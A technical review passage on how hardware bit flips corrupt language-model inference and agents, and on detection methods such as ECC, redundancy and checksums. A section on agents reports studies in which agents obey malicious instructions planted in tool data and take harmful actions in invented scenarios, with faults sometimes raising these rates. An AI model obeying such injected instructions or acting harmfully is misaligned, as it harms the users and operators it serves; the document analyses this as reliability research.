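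This helps explain why studies disagree about normalisation. Sun and colleagues report that it limits activation errors. Chai and colleagues likewise found that errors in a normalisation layer's output generally changed the model's output in less than 2% of cases. But *ReaLM* reports that the most sensitive parts of the model were those feeding a normalisation layer, because one large error in that layer's input distorted all the other numbers. Chai and colleagues' figure covers errors of every size that were still present after normalisation, whereas *ReaLM* attributes the damage to large errors that arrive before it.

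**Residual connections.** Each block of a language model adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a method for locating corrupted blocks, relies on this structure, which in its simplest form is

h_next = h + F(h)

Here h is the block's input and F(h) is what the block computes from it. The correct h still passes through if F(h) is slightly wrong, but if F(h) is enormous, the sum carries the error to every later block. As *FPTQuant* (2025) explains, modern language models normalise the copy of h that enters each calculation, but not the running sum. The later blocks therefore have no information about how large the sum has become, a limitation that *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls "layernorm blindness". They add results of ordinary size to a number in the tens of thousands and cannot outweigh it.

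Errors in late layers do more harm in some experiments, and errors in early layers do more in others. Huang and colleagues argue that activation functions and residual connections naturally help the model correct itself, so errors in early blocks do less harm than errors in late ones. In Phi-3.5-mini, which has 32 blocks, accuracy on science questions was between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in the first 29 blocks, and between 80.2% and 80.4% with faults in the last three. Late faults did slightly more harm, but accuracy without faults was 85.2%, so most of the loss occurred wherever the fault was. *ReaLM*, by contrast, reports that earlier layers are more vulnerable, and Chai and colleagues found that errors in the first layer of Llama3.2-3B changed the output almost 30% of the time, far more often than errors in its middle and later layers.

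Within the last block, Huang and colleagues found that faults did the most harm in the layer that compresses a long list of activations back to the model's normal width, and the least in the layer that expands it. They suggest that expansion dilutes an error and compression concentrates it. But the compressing layer also feeds directly into the running sum and then into normalisation, so *ReaLM*'s explanation fits equally well.

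In its last step, the model gives every possible next token a score. If it always picks the token with the highest score, an error matters only when it changes which token scores highest. If the top two scores are 12 and 9, an error that narrows the gap by 2 doesn't change the choice, but the same error would if the scores were 12 and 11. Chai and colleagues found that errors in the layer that computes these scores were the most likely to change the output. Even in that layer, only about 18% of errors did so in Qwen3-0.6B, the worst case among their six models.

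Researchers first measured many of these effects in image classifiers. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, flipped single bits in simulated hardware running four classifiers, and counted a silent error when the top-ranked class changed. With floating-point numbers, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to cause silent errors, and flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. In AlexNet, ReLU and pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, removed about 84% of the faults before the last layer. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Ares*, raised the bit error rate in stored weights until accuracy fell. Across networks using the same number format, the highest harmless rate ranged from 4 wrong bits per billion to 6 per million. Activations were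 up to 50 times more resilient than weights.

### When the fault hits the program's own arithmetic

A GPU doesn't only compute the model's weights and activations. It also has to work out where each number is in memory. To fetch the number in row 5 and column 7 of a matrix of 16-bit values, for example, the program calculates

address = start + (5 × row length + 7) × 2

because each value occupies two bytes. Chai and colleagues included this arithmetic in their tests, which they ran on an NVIDIA A100. They used two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, with between 0.1 and 3.2 billion weights. They flipped bits in registers, the small stores that hold the numbers an instruction works on, and made 4,000 runs per model with between one and eight faults each.

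On average, one fault led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. Independent faults would produce almost exactly this increase. If each fault has a 21.7% chance of causing a crash or a changed output, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%. The averages are therefore no evidence that several faults make one another worse.

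Crashes were far more common than silent errors. Chai and colleagues found 200 silent errors in a separate set of 18,000 runs with one fault each, a rate of about 1.1%, so crashes must account for most of the 21.7%. With more faults per run, the crash rate rose quickly while the silent error rate grew slowly or levelled off, probably because many runs crashed before they could give a wrong answer.

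The main reason is that an address must be exactly right. Nothing in the program rescales a wrong address or compares it with alternatives, as a network does with its activations. If the flip moves the address outside the program's memory, the GPU stops the program. More than 90% of the crashes had an identifiable cause of this general kind: an address out of range or misaligned, a reference to a register that does not exist, or an invalid operand. Faults in integer instructions, which do most of the address arithmetic, mainly caused crashes. The instructions that add floating-point numbers or multiply matrices were among the least vulnerable.

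The two outcomes also depend on the bit position in different ways:

| Bits flipped in a 32-bit register | Crashes | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 12) | 17% on average | Under 1% |
| Middle (16 to 28) | 17–33% | 0.3–1.15% |
| Bit 30 | 18–30% | Up to 23% in GPT-2 and 24% in Llama 3.2 |

Flips at every bit position caused crashes, since almost any wrong bit can make an address invalid. Even flipping bit 0, the lowest, caused crashes in 26.4% of runs. This is probably because the GPU requires a 16-bit or 32-bit number to start at an even address, and flipping bit 0 makes an even address odd.

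Silent errors, by contrast, were concentrated in bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping bit 31, the sign bit, caused far fewer. In one run, a register held about 0.2 as part of a division. Flipping bit 30 multiplied it by 2¹²⁸ to about 6.8×10³⁷, and the next multiplications carried the error into the model's output. A register can also hold two 16-bit numbers, whose top exponent bits are bits 30 and 14. Chai and colleagues tested only every fourth bit up to 28, so they may have missed a second peak at bit 14.

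Of the 200 silent errors, 89% were wrong numbers and 11% were wrong addresses. A wrong address stays silent if it still points to memory the program is allowed to use. In one case, the GPU computed the correct result and then wrote it to the wrong place. Floating-point instructions caused 59% of all silent errors. Chai and colleagues conclude that protecting floating-point instructions would mainly reduce silent errors, and protecting address arithmetic would mainly reduce crashes.

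Tests that alter only weights or activations cannot detect this second problem. They change a number in a matrix but leave the program's address arithmetic intact, so the GPU still reads and writes in the right places. Even an infinity or a NaN does not normally stop a GPU program, so the run finishes and researchers record either a masked error or a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues, for example, use only these two categories for questions with a definite answer. Such tests can show how a wrong number affects the generated text, but they underestimate how often a hardware fault interrupts the service.

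The exact proportions in Chai and colleagues' study are less certain than the general pattern. Their software chose among executed instructions at random, whereas a particle is more likely to hit a large circuit than a small one, regardless of how many instructions each carries out. The method was also so slow that the team used only one question or passage per task, and results varied widely between them. Some models still solved a school mathematics problem in about 60% of runs with eight faults, while GPT-2's success rate on a Wikipedia passage fell from 68.6% with one fault to below 10% with eight.

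## Which language models, tasks and agents suffer most from bit errors?

A single fault lowers a language model's score on a typical test by about 2% on average. Most faults do no harm, but a few ruin the answer. The losses are larger when the model writes its own answer than when it picks one from a list, and a wrong weight usually does more damage than a wrong activation. Researchers disagree about whether large models, or models built from specialised subnetworks, tolerate faults better. Agents, which are language models that act through software tools, can correct some of their mistakes but not the worst ones.

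### What an average loss means

Sun and colleagues ran the largest set of tests, injecting more than 13 million faults and using about 4,800 GPU-hours. They mainly tested three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3. The models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions on knowledge and common sense. They also did four tasks that required written answers, which were solving school mathematics problems, translating German into English, summarising texts and answering questions about a passage.

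Each run had one fault, at a random place in the model's main matrix multiplications. The fault flipped either one or two bits in an activation, or two bits in a weight. Sun and colleagues left out single flips in weights because error-correcting memory would repair them. An activation fault affected one random step, whereas a weight fault lasted for the whole answer.

On average, the models scored 2.28% lower with a fault than without one. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, 13.09%, on the mathematics problems with weight faults, and Falcon3 lost 9.36% on the same test. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat false claims, changed least, by 0.04% on average. Activation faults even raised some of these scores, since a random error can also turn a wrong choice into the right one.

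Most of the loss seems to come from a few severe failures. When two random bits flip in a 16-bit weight, there is a 12.5% chance that one of them is the dangerous top exponent bit. With weight faults, 13.28% of the answers to the mathematics problems contained repeated or meaningless tokens. Most of this garbled text came from flips in the top two bits, and none came from flips in the fraction. Qwen2.5's loss of 13.09% is about what would result if the model failed nearly every time a fault hit the top exponent bit and worked almost normally otherwise.

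A wrong weight persists on a real server, so a 13% average loss is not spread evenly across users. Roughly seven in eight faulty servers work normally, and the eighth gives garbage to everyone it serves.

Huang and colleagues provide an independent check. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, Google's Gemma 7B and a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on 13 tasks in float16, with one flipped bit per run and ten runs per question in each setting. On the yes-or-no questions, Phi scored 84.00% without any fault. When they flipped bits in activations during prefill, they report that flips in the top exponent bit cut accuracy to 62.8%, while flips in the other positions gave scores from 80.46% to 92.89%. There is no obvious reason why a flipped bit should improve accuracy by almost nine percentage points.

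When they chose the bit at random in the same setting, Phi scored 82.71%. If all 16 positions were equally likely, the 15 other than the top exponent bit must have averaged 84.04%, which is almost exactly the score without faults. The top exponent bit can therefore explain the entire average loss. The spread among the other positions is probably chance or a reporting error, so their ranking means little.

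The results for two flipped bits fit the same explanation. Across all 13 tasks, Phi averaged 65.5% without faults, 63.97% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.92% with two in the same weight. Two flips are twice as likely as one to include the dangerous bit, and the loss slightly more than doubled, from about 1.6 points to 3.6.

### Changed answers and wrong answers

Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong answers to the mathematics problems into garbled text and fluent answers containing a mistake, which are harder to notice. Most were fluent, except when weight faults hit Qwen2.5. In one example, a fault turned a plus into a minus in the second step of a solution, and the model carried the error through to its final answer. The share of fluent mistakes may be too high, however, because Sun and colleagues count every answer that differs from the reference solution, which can include mistakes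 the model would have made without a fault.

In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured separately how often a fault changes an answer and how often it makes a correct answer wrong. They flipped bits in the part of Qwen3-8B's key-value cache that holds a shared system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every request. The serving software computes this part once, and all requests with the same opening text read the same copy, so one flip can affect every later user until the software discards that copy. The study concerns deliberate tampering, but the damaged value was chosen at random, so the results are also relevant to accidental faults.

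These are the results for questions that the model answered correctly before a flip in the highest fraction bit:

| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short Python programs | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Difficult multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Many different programs can pass the same tests, but a trivia answer is so short that changing it usually changes the fact. The 2.3% is a rough estimate because the answers to only four programming problems ever went from right to wrong.

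Some variation of this kind occurs without a fault. When Yamamoto and Matsuura grouped the requests differently for processing, 11% of the programs changed, though none became wrong. The same regrouping made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong, compared with 3.8% after a bit flip.

Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model was already unsure of. Yamamoto and Matsuura had the model answer each question 16 times with random sampling and no fault. In the trivia test, at least one of the 16 answers was wrong for 11% of the questions, and all the harm occurred on these questions. A flip can also weaken the effect of an instruction. The shared prompt told the model to refuse medical questions, but with 11 of the 30 flips, the model refused at least one such question and then made a medical claim. This happened on only two of about 90 test requests.

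### Which tasks lose most

In Sun and colleagues' tests, performance fell by an average of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on written tasks. They say the drop was smaller on multiple-choice tasks because a small shift in the options' scores often leaves the same option on top, whereas in a written answer each wrong token can lead to an error in the next.

Their figures suggest that the second reason explains little of the loss on the mathematics problems, the most vulnerable task. Performance there fell by an average of 3.85% across two models and three kinds of fault, but weight faults alone reduced it by 13.09% in one model and 9.36% in the other. If the average gives all six combinations equal weight, activation faults must have reduced it by well under 1%. Momentary errors in the reasoning seldom changed the result, and nearly all the damage came from weights that stayed wrong.

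Guessing probably also explains part of the gap. A model ruined by a fault still picks the right answer from four options about a quarter of the time, but it almost never solves a mathematics problem when its output is garbled.

Huang and colleagues also found the largest losses on tasks that required written output. Averaged over their three models, accuracy on a set of Python programming problems fell from 42.43% to 37.43% with weight faults. They report losses in percentage points, whereas Sun and colleagues report them relative to the fault-free score. In relative terms, the five-point drop is a loss of 12%, close to Sun and colleagues' worst case. A loss can also be small because the models do poorly even without faults, as they did on questions in many languages, where injected errors had hardly any measurable effect.

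Chai and colleagues found the opposite for mathematics. The same kind of school problem was among the most robust of their six tasks, while summaries and ordinary prose suffered most. However, they tested only one mathematics problem, which every model reliably solved. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura's results, bit errors are least likely to harm answers to such problems.

Sun and colleagues also compared solving the mathematics problems step by step, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, with giving only the final number. Both models were more resilient when they wrote out the steps. Activation faults during the reasoning barely changed the final answers. With weight faults, the models kept about 90% of their normal score, which was still better than without the steps. However, the design of the activation-fault test favours reasoning, because the faults struck only while the model was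 writing its steps, not its final answer. When a model gives only a number, the faults can only strike the final answer.

Generating text with beam search can also help. This method keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable one overall, so it can drop a candidate that contains a corrupted token. It reduced the harm from activation faults in two models specialised for translation and summaries, and keeping two candidates gave most of the benefit. The summary model also tolerated weight faults better than the general model it came from.

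### When the error strikes and how long it lasts

Huang and colleagues injected faults at three stages: prefill, when the model reads the prompt; the first token of the answer; and a random later token. Averaging their results over the three models and over each group of tasks gives these losses, in percentage points:

| Stage | Multiple choice, activation fault | Multiple choice, weight fault | Written answer, activation fault | Written answer, weight fault |
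|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| First token | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Later token | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In a multiple-choice test, the first token is the answer, so later faults cannot affect the score. Later faults can affect longer answers, but the figures probably underestimate their effect. The programming test allowed up to 512 tokens, and Huang and colleagues note that some faults may have struck after a short answer was complete.

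Early tokens were more sensitive than late ones, probably because they set the direction of the solution. Huang and colleagues also took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token. At most positions nearly all the answers stayed correct, but at two positions accuracy dropped by up to 10%. They suggest that such tokens are important to the reasoning, for example numbers that the model uses later.

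The paper's table of results has no error margins, so small differences in it may be due to chance. For example, a weight fault that begins during prefill is still present when the model writes its first token, so it should do at least as much harm as a fault that begins at that token. For written answers, however, the table shows slightly less harm from faults that begin during prefill.

The location of the fault matters as well. In the last block, the compressing layer was the most vulnerable. Faults there lowered Phi's score on the yes-or-no questions by 7 points, and DeepSeek's and Gemma's by about 10 each. Faults in the key-value cache lowered scores less, by 0.23 to 0.78 points on science questions. Phi's accuracy varied greatly with which layer's cache was faulty, from 82.5% for one layer to 73.3% for the next, but without error margins it is hard to say how much of this was chance.

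Sun and colleagues conclude that weight faults are consistently worse than activation faults. Huang and colleagues found the reverse on all nine of their multiple-choice tasks when faults occurred at the first-token stage. The two results are compatible because a multiple-choice prompt may have hundreds of tokens, and only the calculations for the last one directly produce the answer. Huang and colleagues aimed their first-token faults at those calculations, whereas Sun and colleagues' random activation faults rarely hit them. During prefill, where Huang and colleagues' faults were also spread over many tokens, weight faults did more harm on seven of the nine tasks.

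Sun and colleagues advise designers to protect memory first. That advice depends on how often each fault occurs and how much harm it does. The usual error-correcting code detects double flips, so the double flips in these tests would be silent only in memory where that code is absent or switched off. On a GPU with protected memory, wrong arithmetic is the more likely source of silent errors. A defective multiplier could also corrupt activations repeatedly during one answer, which neither study tested.

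### Number formats

Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Sun and colleagues found the same order among the three floating-point formats.

The advantage of float32 over bfloat16 comes partly from the test method. A flip in the top exponent bit is equally severe in both formats, but a random flip hits that bit once in 32 times in float32 and once in 16 times in bfloat16. In deployment, a float32 model also takes up twice as much memory, so it would suffer twice as many flips at the same bit error rate. Both versions should therefore have the same number of flips in the top exponent bit. The advantage of float16 remains, because its largest possible error is much smaller.

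Sun and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B quantised to 4-bit and 8-bit weights on four multiple-choice tests, and both kept nearly 100% of their score after two bit flips in a weight.

Enough flips can still break such a model. *Rotated Robustness* flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits of an 8-bit version of the small OPT-125M, or as many as 300,000 bits at once. The model's ability to predict text collapsed in 26 of 500 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. Just one of the flips was enough to reproduce some of the collapses.

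### Larger models and models with experts

Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 in five sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and found no clear relation between size and resilience. But Chai and colleagues found that the larger of two models from the same family always had the lower overall failure rate. Most of the failures they counted were crashes, which Sun and colleagues' method cannot produce, so the two studies measured largely different things.

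Chai and colleagues' more detailed results on model size are mixed. They also measured how often an error in the output of a model component changed the final text. By this measure, the larger GPT-2 and Qwen3 models were 44% and 46% less vulnerable than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama was 15% more vulnerable. In task-by-task comparisons, the larger model was more reliable in 7 cases and less reliable in 11.

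All these tests inject the same number of faults into small and large models. In service, the number of memory faults grows with the amount of memory. If each fault does equal harm at every size, a model with 32 billion weights will suffer about 21 times as much harm from them as one with 1.5 billion. This may be what Sun and colleagues mean when they write, in the same paper, that larger models are becoming more vulnerable to memory faults.

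The same issue affects a comparison in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), a study of deliberate attacks. After 5,000 bit flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights had an accuracy of 4.8%, while one with 70 billion had 58.4%. But the larger model had nearly 47 times as many weights, so a much smaller fraction of them was altered. At the smaller model's bit error rate, it would have had more than 230,000 flips.

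Experiments that fix the bit error rate avoid this problem, because larger models receive more flips. *RangeGuard* (2026) fixed the rate for errors in both weights and activations. At one wrong bit in a trillion, trials averaged only 0.15 flips, yet one in 100 collapsed. At one in a billion, most trials with a Llama 3.2 model collapsed.

Size also complicates the results for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of several specialised subnetworks, called experts. Sun and colleagues compared an 18.4-billion-weight mixture model with an ordinary 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. The mixture model was slightly less resilient on multiple-choice questions but more resilient on translation and questions about a passage. Their explanation is that about a quarter of the prompt's tokens pass through any given expert, so an error in a faulty expert spreads to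 the other tokens and changes which experts they use in later layers. During a long answer, they say, most new tokens avoid the faulty expert.

Huang and colleagues compared Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 41.9 billion weights, to the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini. With weight faults, the mixture-of-experts model lost less even on multiple-choice questions. During prefill, it lost 0.7 points on science questions and 1.5 on yes-or-no questions, while Phi-3.5-mini lost 1.4 and 2.3. They attribute this to unused experts, since only 20–30% of the experts took part and faults in the others had no effect. With activation faults, neither model did consistently better.

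The studies disagree about weight faults in multiple-choice tests. They used different models, and Sun and colleagues flipped two bits while Huang and colleagues flipped one. Sun and colleagues' mixture model was also a version published by an individual user, so its routing may not be typical. The difference they found was slight, so it is weak evidence against mixture models in general.

At the same bit error rate, Phi-3.5-MoE would have about 11 times as many faults as Phi-3.5-mini because it has 11 times as many weights. Each fault would cause a smaller loss, but the total harm would still be roughly five to seven times as great, so Huang and colleagues' result does not show that a mixture model is safer in service.

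The router in a mixture-of-experts model is sensitive to faults. When Sun and colleagues injected faults only into the router's weights, the model chose different experts in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs produced at least one different token. The translation score fell by about 2%. Huang and colleagues point out that the router holds less than 0.1% of the model's weights, so random faults rarely hit it.

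### What happens when the model is an agent

An agent uses a language model repeatedly. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. A wrong output can therefore cause a wrong action, but the agent may detect the failure and try again.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,814 agent runs on 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 fault-free runs and 15 to 25 faulty runs per task. In each faulty run, two bits in one random weight were flipped and stayed flipped throughout. The tools and their environment worked correctly. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and some tests also used Qwen3.8-27B and Granite 4.1-30B.

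The tasks came in three sets. In HomeBench, the agent controls household devices in a single turn. In AgentDojo, it uses tools over several turns, and some of the data it reads contains malicious instructions. In Agentic Misalignment, it faces invented scenarios where it could choose a harmful action.

AgentDojo allows an agent to recover from a mistake. When a fault made the model call a tool in the wrong format, the agent sometimes detected that the call had no effect, or checked it against the tool's description, and then sent a corrected call. Other faults made the model repeat a single token until it reached its length limit.

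| Model | Malformed tool calls | Task completed despite them | Endless repetition | Task completed despite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite 4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0% |

No agent recovered from endless repetition, partly because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. Even if AgentDojo had allowed a retry, the model would have used the same corrupted weight.

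Rubey and colleagues describe malformed-call rates, such as the 61.4% for Qwen3.8, both as a share of runs and as a share of all tool calls. The 61.4% is more likely a share of tool calls. If 61.4% of runs had a malformed call and only 25.9% of those succeeded, the overall success rate could not exceed 54.5%, yet they report 57.0%. They also do not report how often the model makes malformed calls without a fault. Qwen3.8 completed more tasks with faults (57.0%) than without (51.0%), so many of its malformed calls may have had other causes.

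Faults also increased the agents' mean text output by 38.0% over the three sets of tasks, and by 51.3% on HomeBench, where accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. Endless repetition accounts for 96.0% of the additional tokens, although Rubey and colleagues present the increase as a result of agents recovering from faults. Without the repetition, output would have risen by about 1.5%. A simple check for repeated tokens could therefore prevent almost all of the increase.

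In the more worrying runs, the agent wrote fluently and used its tools correctly but did the wrong thing. For example, it misread a number, changed a transaction without justification or sent a report to the wrong place. Each action was valid in form, so a format check would not catch it. Rubey and colleagues do not report how often such errors occur and leave that question for future work.

They also report that faults can change how often an agent behaves harmfully. In Agentic Misalignment, Qwen3.6 acted harmfully in 33.3% of fault-free runs and 42.2% of faulty ones. The paper gives only percentages, but they match 6 of 18 runs and 38 of 90, respectively. With those counts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.6, meaning that if faults had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 60% of the time.

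The number of fault-free runs may have been higher than 18, which is hard to reconcile with 8 to 13 runs per task. Totals of 54 or 72 would fit both the percentages and the design, but the p-value would still be between about 0.25 and 0.4. For the other two models, harmful actions became slightly less common with faults. The results therefore provide no evidence that random faults make agents more harmful. Reliably detecting a real increase from 33% to 42% would take more than 400 runs with faults and as many without.

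On average, faults also hardly changed how often the agents obeyed malicious instructions. Rubey and colleagues then picked one fault that had led to a security failure and repeated all the AgentDojo tasks with it. The agent obeyed malicious instructions 43% of the time instead of 31%, but did its ordinary work as well as before. This suggests that a damaged model can become less secure without performing visibly worse. It doesn't show how common such faults are, because the researchers chose this one for its effect.

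In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) published a large set of error-injection tests on an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. In this agent, a language model plans the subtasks and a smaller controller chooses each movement. The injected errors imitated arithmetic faults at low voltage, and Xie and colleagues repeated each trial at least 100 times. *CREATE* predates the work of Rubey and colleagues, which they call the first systematic study of random hardware faults in language-model agents.

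The planner and the controller both worked well up to about one wrong bit in 10 million. As the error rate rose further, the planner failed much sooner than the controller. Xie and colleagues trace this weakness to a few unusually large activations in the language model and the normalisation that follows them. The controller also takes hundreds of steps per subtask, so it may have more chances to recover from a wrong one, whereas a bad plan can misdirect all the steps that follow.

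## How are errors caught and corrected while a model runs?

To catch a wrong value, a system must compare it with extra stored bits, a second calculation, a checksum or a record of normal values. Methods that catch more kinds of error usually add more overhead. Running every calculation twice exposes almost any transient error but doubles the arithmetic. Checking that activations stay within their usual range slows a language model by only a few per cent, but misses any error that stays within that range. These methods check the work the model does for its users, whereas operators use separate tests to find faulty chips.

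### Stronger memory codes and scrubbing

The usual server error-correcting code can repair one flipped bit in a word but not two, so an error becomes unrepairable if a second flip hits the same word before the first is corrected. Scrubbing reduces this risk. The memory controller periodically reads every word, repairs any single flip and writes the corrected word back. If flips hit a word at random at a low rate of r per hour and the controller scrubs it every T hours, the chance of two flips in one interval is about (rT)²/2. There are 1/T intervals per hour, so double flips occur about r²T/2 times per hour, and scrubbing twice as often halves that rate.

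Scrubbing doesn't help when one particle flips two bits of a word at once. Designers make this less likely by placing neighbouring cells in different words, so that one strike causes two separate, repairable flips. They can also use a stronger code that repairs any two flips in a 64-bit word and detects three, but it needs 15 check bits instead of 8. Such a code would have repaired the 17 double flips that Cui and colleagues counted on Delta's H100 GPUs.

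Other codes treat a group of bits as one symbol and can repair that symbol no matter how many of its bits are wrong. If each memory chip supplies one symbol of every word, a server can keep running after an entire chip fails, a feature often sold as "chipkill".

A model's weights don't change during inference, so they can be protected with a simpler safeguard. The server can store a checksum for each block of weights, recalculate it periodically and reload the block from disk if the checksum has changed. Until the next check, every user gets answers from the damaged weights.

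### Running the work two or three times

The simplest check on arithmetic is to do it twice and compare the results, a method called dual modular redundancy. A difference reveals an error but not which result is wrong, so the system has to run the work again. With three copies, or triple modular redundancy, the system can use the result that at least two copies produce and continue without a pause.

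If each of the three copies errs independently with probability p, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 3p². For a p of one in a million, that is 3 in a trillion. But if 1% of errors affect all three copies in the same way, the vote gives a wrong result once in 100 million times, more than 3,000 times as often.

Comparing identical copies can miss a fault that they share. Two runs on one GPU use the same circuits, so a permanent defect can corrupt both. Two GPUs of the same type share any mistake in the chip's design. Two copies that read the same weights or key-value cache will agree even when a flipped bit in that data has changed the answer. The comparison or vote is also a calculation that can go wrong. Running the second copy on another machine, with its own weights and cache, avoids some of these problems but takes more hardware.

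A second run should add about 100% to the arithmetic. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) reports a total overhead of more than 200% for matrix multiplication, so storing and comparing the results may also take considerable time. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) duplicated all the operations of language-model training with only 3–14% overhead on up to 32 GPUs, by using idle GPU time and the repeated calculations that training already contains. Inference has few of these, so the low overhead would not carry over.

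Lockstep processors run the same instructions on two cores, and a comparator checks the cores' outputs at every clock cycle. Car controllers often use this design, and safety rules in some industries call for this kind of redundancy. The second core may run a few cycles behind the first so that a brief voltage dip affects them at different points in the program.

Lockstep requires both copies to produce exactly the same bits. This is harder to guarantee on GPUs, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, repeated 44 test calculations on one GPU and got identical bits each time, but warns that this holds only for that combination of chip and software. Comparing answers from two busy servers would also raise many false alarms unless both grouped their requests the same way, because regrouping alone changed some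 answers in Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests.

A related method uses less hardware than duplication. It adds a second storage circuit that samples each signal slightly later than the first. If the two samples differ, the signal arrived late. This catches timing errors but not other errors, such as a multiplier returning the wrong number on time. *ReaLM* rates the method's detection ability as high but its suitability for large AI accelerators as low.

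Selective duplication repeats only part of the computation. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of training, repeats the calculations that produce the queries and keys in attention and uses a less compute-intensive safeguard elsewhere. The recalculation caught every error injected directly into the values it protects. Overall, the system caught 71% of injected errors in a small Llama model and 63% in a small Qwen model, with one false alarm in 1,628 error-free steps. When only ten values were wrong, it caught just over 40% of errors in both models.

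Partial checking works better against a defective chip than against a single particle strike, because a defect can cause many errors and each one is another chance to catch it. If a system checks a random 5% of operations, and its check recognises the errors, it has a 95% chance of exposing the chip within about 59 errors. This does not protect the users who received the earlier errors.

### Checking a matrix multiplication with checksums

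Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984, checks a matrix multiplication without repeating all of it. It works because adding up the rows of the first matrix and multiplying the result by the second matrix gives the same totals as adding up the rows of the product.

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. The check has four steps:

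1. Add up the columns of A, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6.
2. Multiply these sums by W. The results are 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72, which are the column sums that the product must have.
3. Calculate the product itself, AW = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].
4. Add up its columns. They give 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72, so the check passes.

Now suppose a bit flip turns the 50 into 58. The second column then adds up to 80 instead of 72, which is 8 too high. A row checksum shows which row contains the error. The rows of W add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives the correct row totals, 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. The actual rows add up to 41 and 101, so the second row is also 8 too high. The error must be where the second row and second column meet, and subtracting 8 restores the 50.

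Gao and colleagues instead locate the error with two row checksums. The first adds the entries, and the second multiplies each entry by its position before adding. In the damaged row, the first checksum is off by 8. The second is 1×43 + 2×58 = 159 instead of 143, so it is off by 16. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, the position of the wrong entry.

This repair assumes that each row has at most one error. If the first and third entries of a longer row are both 8 too high, the plain difference is 16 and the weighted difference is 8 + 24 = 32. The ratio is again 2, so the system subtracts 16 from the second entry, which was correct. The row now has three wrong entries but passes both checks. Recalculating the row would be safer than repairing it.

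Such cases may be common in practice. In the simulated GPU faults that Tung and colleagues studied, single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. The errors also formed patterns that repeated at regular intervals across the output, matching how the GPU groups its threads.

Checksums can also miss a wrong weight. If the 8 in W becomes a 9 before the multiplication, the second column of the product adds up to 78. The expected sum is also 4×6 + 6×9 = 78 because it is calculated from the damaged W, so the check passes. The system can catch this error if it stored the row sums of W when it loaded the model. The expected row sums calculated from those stored values are 41 and 93, but the rows of the damaged product add up to 43 and 97.

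The proportion of extra computation a column check adds depends on how many tokens the system processes together. Multiplying the activations A of m tokens by a matrix W with k rows and n columns takes m×k×n multiplications, and the column check adds k×n, or 1/m as many. With 64 tokens, this is under 2%. With a single token, the column sums of A are A itself, so the check repeats the whole calculation. A row check with stored sums of W needs only about 1/n as many multiplications as the product, whatever the number of tokens, though the system still has to read and add up all the outputs.

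Measured overheads are higher than expected from these counts, because a GPU also spends time moving data. Gao and colleagues report an average overhead of 11.98% on an AI accelerator. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) reports 6–13% on NVIDIA L40S GPUs running Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion weights. This excludes the time taken to calculate the error threshold, which was measured separately, so the full overhead would be higher.

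Checksums cover only matrix multiplications, and some of those are hard to check. Fast GPU code often merges the multiplications inside attention with the steps between them, so Altenbernd and colleagues left those multiplications unprotected. *FT-Transformer* (2025) builds the checks into the merged program, using checksums for the multiplications and limits on selected values.

### Why rounding forces a tolerance

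With whole numbers, the two sums in a checksum match exactly. Floating-point calculations round their results, and the two sums round differently, so they rarely match exactly even on healthy hardware. The check therefore needs a tolerance large enough to avoid false alarms on healthy chips but small enough to catch real errors.

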